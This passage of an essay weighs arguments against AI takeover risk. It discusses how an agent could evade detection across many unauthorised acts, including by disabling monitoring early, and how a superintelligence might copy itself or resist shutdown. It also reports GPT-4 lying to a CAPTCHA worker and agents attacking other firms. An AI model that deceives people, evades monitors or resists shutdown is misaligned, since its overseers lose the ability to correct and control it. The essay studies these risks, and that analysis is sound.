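The agent in the example makes one choice, and then its task is over. A system seizing power would have to keep working toward that end for months, through software updates and attempts to stop it. Today's agents often drift from their original task, as Cal Newport's comparison with a game of telephone suggests. A deflationist could therefore say that language models have no aims that carry over from one job to the next. This claim is more useful than Searle's because researchers can test it. They could give one model hundreds of unrelated jobs and check whether it kept doing the same unrequested thing, such as collecting passwords. If it didn't, that would be good evidence against a takeover by that model. The result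 might not last, because extra access helps with nearly every job, so training could make collecting it a habit.

The example also gives the agent its two options and their chances of success. A real agent would have to think of the options and estimate the chances itself. It would also have to combine many actions, and an action that looks worthwhile by itself can be part of a plan that is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a takeover required 30 unauthorised acts, and the operators had a 10 per cent chance of catching each one. Every act would easily beat the authorised alternative, but the chance of completing all 30 undetected would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. AI systems could therefore cheat constantly and still rarely get far with a takeover.

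The 4 per cent figure holds only if the acts are independent and catching the agent once is enough to stop it. If the agent disabled the monitoring early, it would be less likely to be caught in every later act. Operators may also see a warning and fail to act on it, as OpenAI's did before the July attack. But operators who do catch an agent will probably watch it more closely afterwards.

Finally, the agent needs access to things such as money, machinery, weapons, or people who will do what it says. A chatbot that isn't connected to anything else can only persuade its users. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit the power of AI systems therefore makes sense whether or not the systems have goals.

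### Chances to intervene

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out three common objections as numbered premises and then criticise them. By existential risk they mean mainly extinction. They are not neutral, since Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. They find little evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

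According to another objection, which they call the argument from human frailty, AI could threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed and gullibility. On this view, we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so we needn't spend much on studying takeover. Many deflationists made a similar argument when they blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's carelessness.

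Swoboda and colleagues reply that the argument risks becoming trivial. Some human decision lies behind every technological disaster, so the advice to "reduce human failings" doesn't help until someone works out which failings would be fatal. That may require studying the scenarios we would ignore if we accepted the argument. This is a good reply. Pilots' mistakes cause many plane crashes, and investigators study those crashes in detail to learn which mistakes matter.

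The most important objection is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent AI could exist and that its goals could conflict with ours, so it doesn't depend on deflationism. The chances include:

- deciding whether to build a superintelligent AI;
- keeping control of the resources it needs, such as electricity and chips;
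- deciding whether to automate the whole economy;
- keeping it away from weapons of mass destruction;
- switching it off if it becomes a threat.

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is simple: "don't build one." Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve people because it would rely on them to supply power and parts until machines could run the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to kill them and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning about existential risk from AI, mainly through misuse.

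Swoboda and colleagues think there would be little chance of stopping a superintelligence once it is built. It could make money on financial markets, persuade people with its messages, and hack into weapons systems. It could also copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down.

Swoboda and colleagues use Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. It follows almost directly that a superintelligence would outwit its operators. But a less rounded system might be brilliant at hacking and poor at persuasion or running a business, and people would have a much better chance of stopping it. AI has improved unevenly so far, so the first very dangerous systems may well be like this. Later chances to stop them could then be worth more than Swoboda and colleagues allow.

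They have more hope that people could decide not to build a superintelligence, but that would require people to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. Models sometimes gain abilities that nobody predicted, and companies have a financial reason to play down the danger. No leading AI company joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for. OpenAI did delay training runs, but only after the Hugging Face attack embarrassed it.

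The objection also concludes only that people will be *able* to prevent a takeover, not that they will. The five chances to intervene may not be separate safeguards, because the same commercial rivalry could lead people to pass up all of them.

Even if machines have no goals, a program could resist being switched off if training had rewarded it for staying on, as the example of the 20 per cent chance of shutdown shows. Denying machine goals therefore does not establish that an off switch would be reliable. Developers could reduce the problem by giving a program the score it was expected to earn whenever they stopped it, so that it would gain nothing by preventing shutdown. They would still have to check that the program had learned what they intended.

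### How far debunking explanations reach

People often defend the claim that AI has no goals by offering more mundane explanations for its behaviour. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* does this with the CAPTCHA story that Marcus and Dennett both cited, in which GPT-4 persuaded a worker to help it by pretending to have poor eyesight. Researchers had told the model to hire a person, given it the false name Mary Brown and a credit card, and reminded it of the problem when it lost track. A language model was also likely to produce that excuse, because the internet is full of complaints that CAPTCHAs are hard for people who can't see well.

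This explanation refutes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account, in which GPT-4 came up with the plan by itself, but the lie still worked.

Some such explanations are meant to show that a mental state is superfluous, because we can explain the behaviour without it. Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, reply that this succeeds only if the two explanations compete. A woman may have walked to the kitchen because she wanted coffee, even if a neurologist can explain which nerve signals made her walk there. In the same way, a model may be predicting the next word and also trying to pass a test.

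A simpler explanation also has to help us predict behavior. "It predicts the next word" fits anything a language model might write, so it doesn't help us guess what the model will write next. Someone deciding whether to give an agent an administrator's password would find it much more useful to know that the agent tends to break rules when it gets stuck. That description may sound too human, but it helps predict what the agent will do.

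Other debunking explanations are meant to rule out a mental state by showing that the model has the wrong kind of history for it. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued that a language model can't understand its readers because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that models might learn to represent people's states of mind anyway, especially when developers train them on people's preferences. They add that cognitive science is too young for anyone to say with confidence which histories a mental state requires.

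They then suggest a minimal sense in which a model could have a desire. It would need an internal state that represents some outcome and affects its behaviour the way a desire usually does, but it wouldn't need to feel anything.

People who say that AI can't take over because it has no goals face a dilemma. If a goal is a conscious desire, they may well be right that AI has none, but a system can do all the dangerous things without one. If a goal is an internal state that steers a system towards an outcome, its absence would be reassuring, but they have to show that it is absent. Pointing out that a model predicts words or learned from text doesn't show this.

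Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the debunking arguments don't rule out language models having goals in this minimal sense, but do not prove that models have them. They say we should attribute such states cautiously and be ready to change our minds. Even a model that wanted, in their sense, to finish a repair might want nothing else, so we would need separate evidence that it wanted power.

### Reasons that don't depend on deflationism

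A reason for doubting AI takeover depends on deflationism if it would fail once we supposed that machines have goals. Searle's argument would fail in that case. Archer and Suhendra's would fail if machines also learned to question their commands. Several other reasons would still hold, and critics often mix them with the claim that machines have no goals.

An essay in Persuasion, a magazine that Yascha Mounk founded, replies to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence. It argues that the case for a ban wrongly assumes that intelligence is measurable, that AI can improve itself without limit, and that machines will develop goals of their own. Only the objection about goals is deflationist. The objection about self-improvement is that nearly every real process eventually stops improving. That is probably true, but the limit may be very high. Airliners, for example, stopped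 getting faster decades ago but are still much faster than any bird.

Brown is also sceptical about what AI will be able to do. He thinks reinforcement learning works well in simple video games but badly in the real world, because there are too many possible situations to learn by trial and error. This was a good objection to systems that started with no prior knowledge. Developers now use the method on language models that have already learned a great deal from text, and the results in programming and hacking suggest that this avoids much of the problem. Brown does think AI threatens civilisation, but not because he expects it to become superhumanly intelligent.

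Other critics think a takeover is possible but too unlikely to worry about. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan says we may already have something like artificial general intelligence. Yet he compares extinction by AI to an alien landing, and contrasts both with biological and nuclear war, which he considers real risks. The comparison with aliens is weak because companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and their AI agents have already attacked other firms, whereas we have no evidence that any aliens are on their way. AI could also make biological war more likely, and Kaplan takes that risk seriously.

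The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes a more careful sceptic, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. He calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because each relies on untestable assumptions about events. He and his colleagues studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule it out, but found that it would require human action and that anyone who tried would face serious obstacles. This is a stronger reason for doubt than any argument about consciousness, because it concerns what would have to happen. It is less relevant to takeover, since a system, or the people using it, could seize power while leaving nearly everybody alive. The newspaper also claims that the AI systems blamed for recent incidents are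 still under their handlers' control, which is hard to accept given that OpenAI didn't know for days what its agents had done.

The remaining reasons concern policy. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue*, want regulators to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how organisations are building AI into their work. The Persuasion essay argues that restrictions could deprive us of new vaccines and other protection against disasters, and that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Someone who thought a takeover quite possible could still oppose a ban to avoid losing those benefits, or because it would be impossible to enforce. But a technology can do far more good than harm and still need strict precautions, as surgery does.
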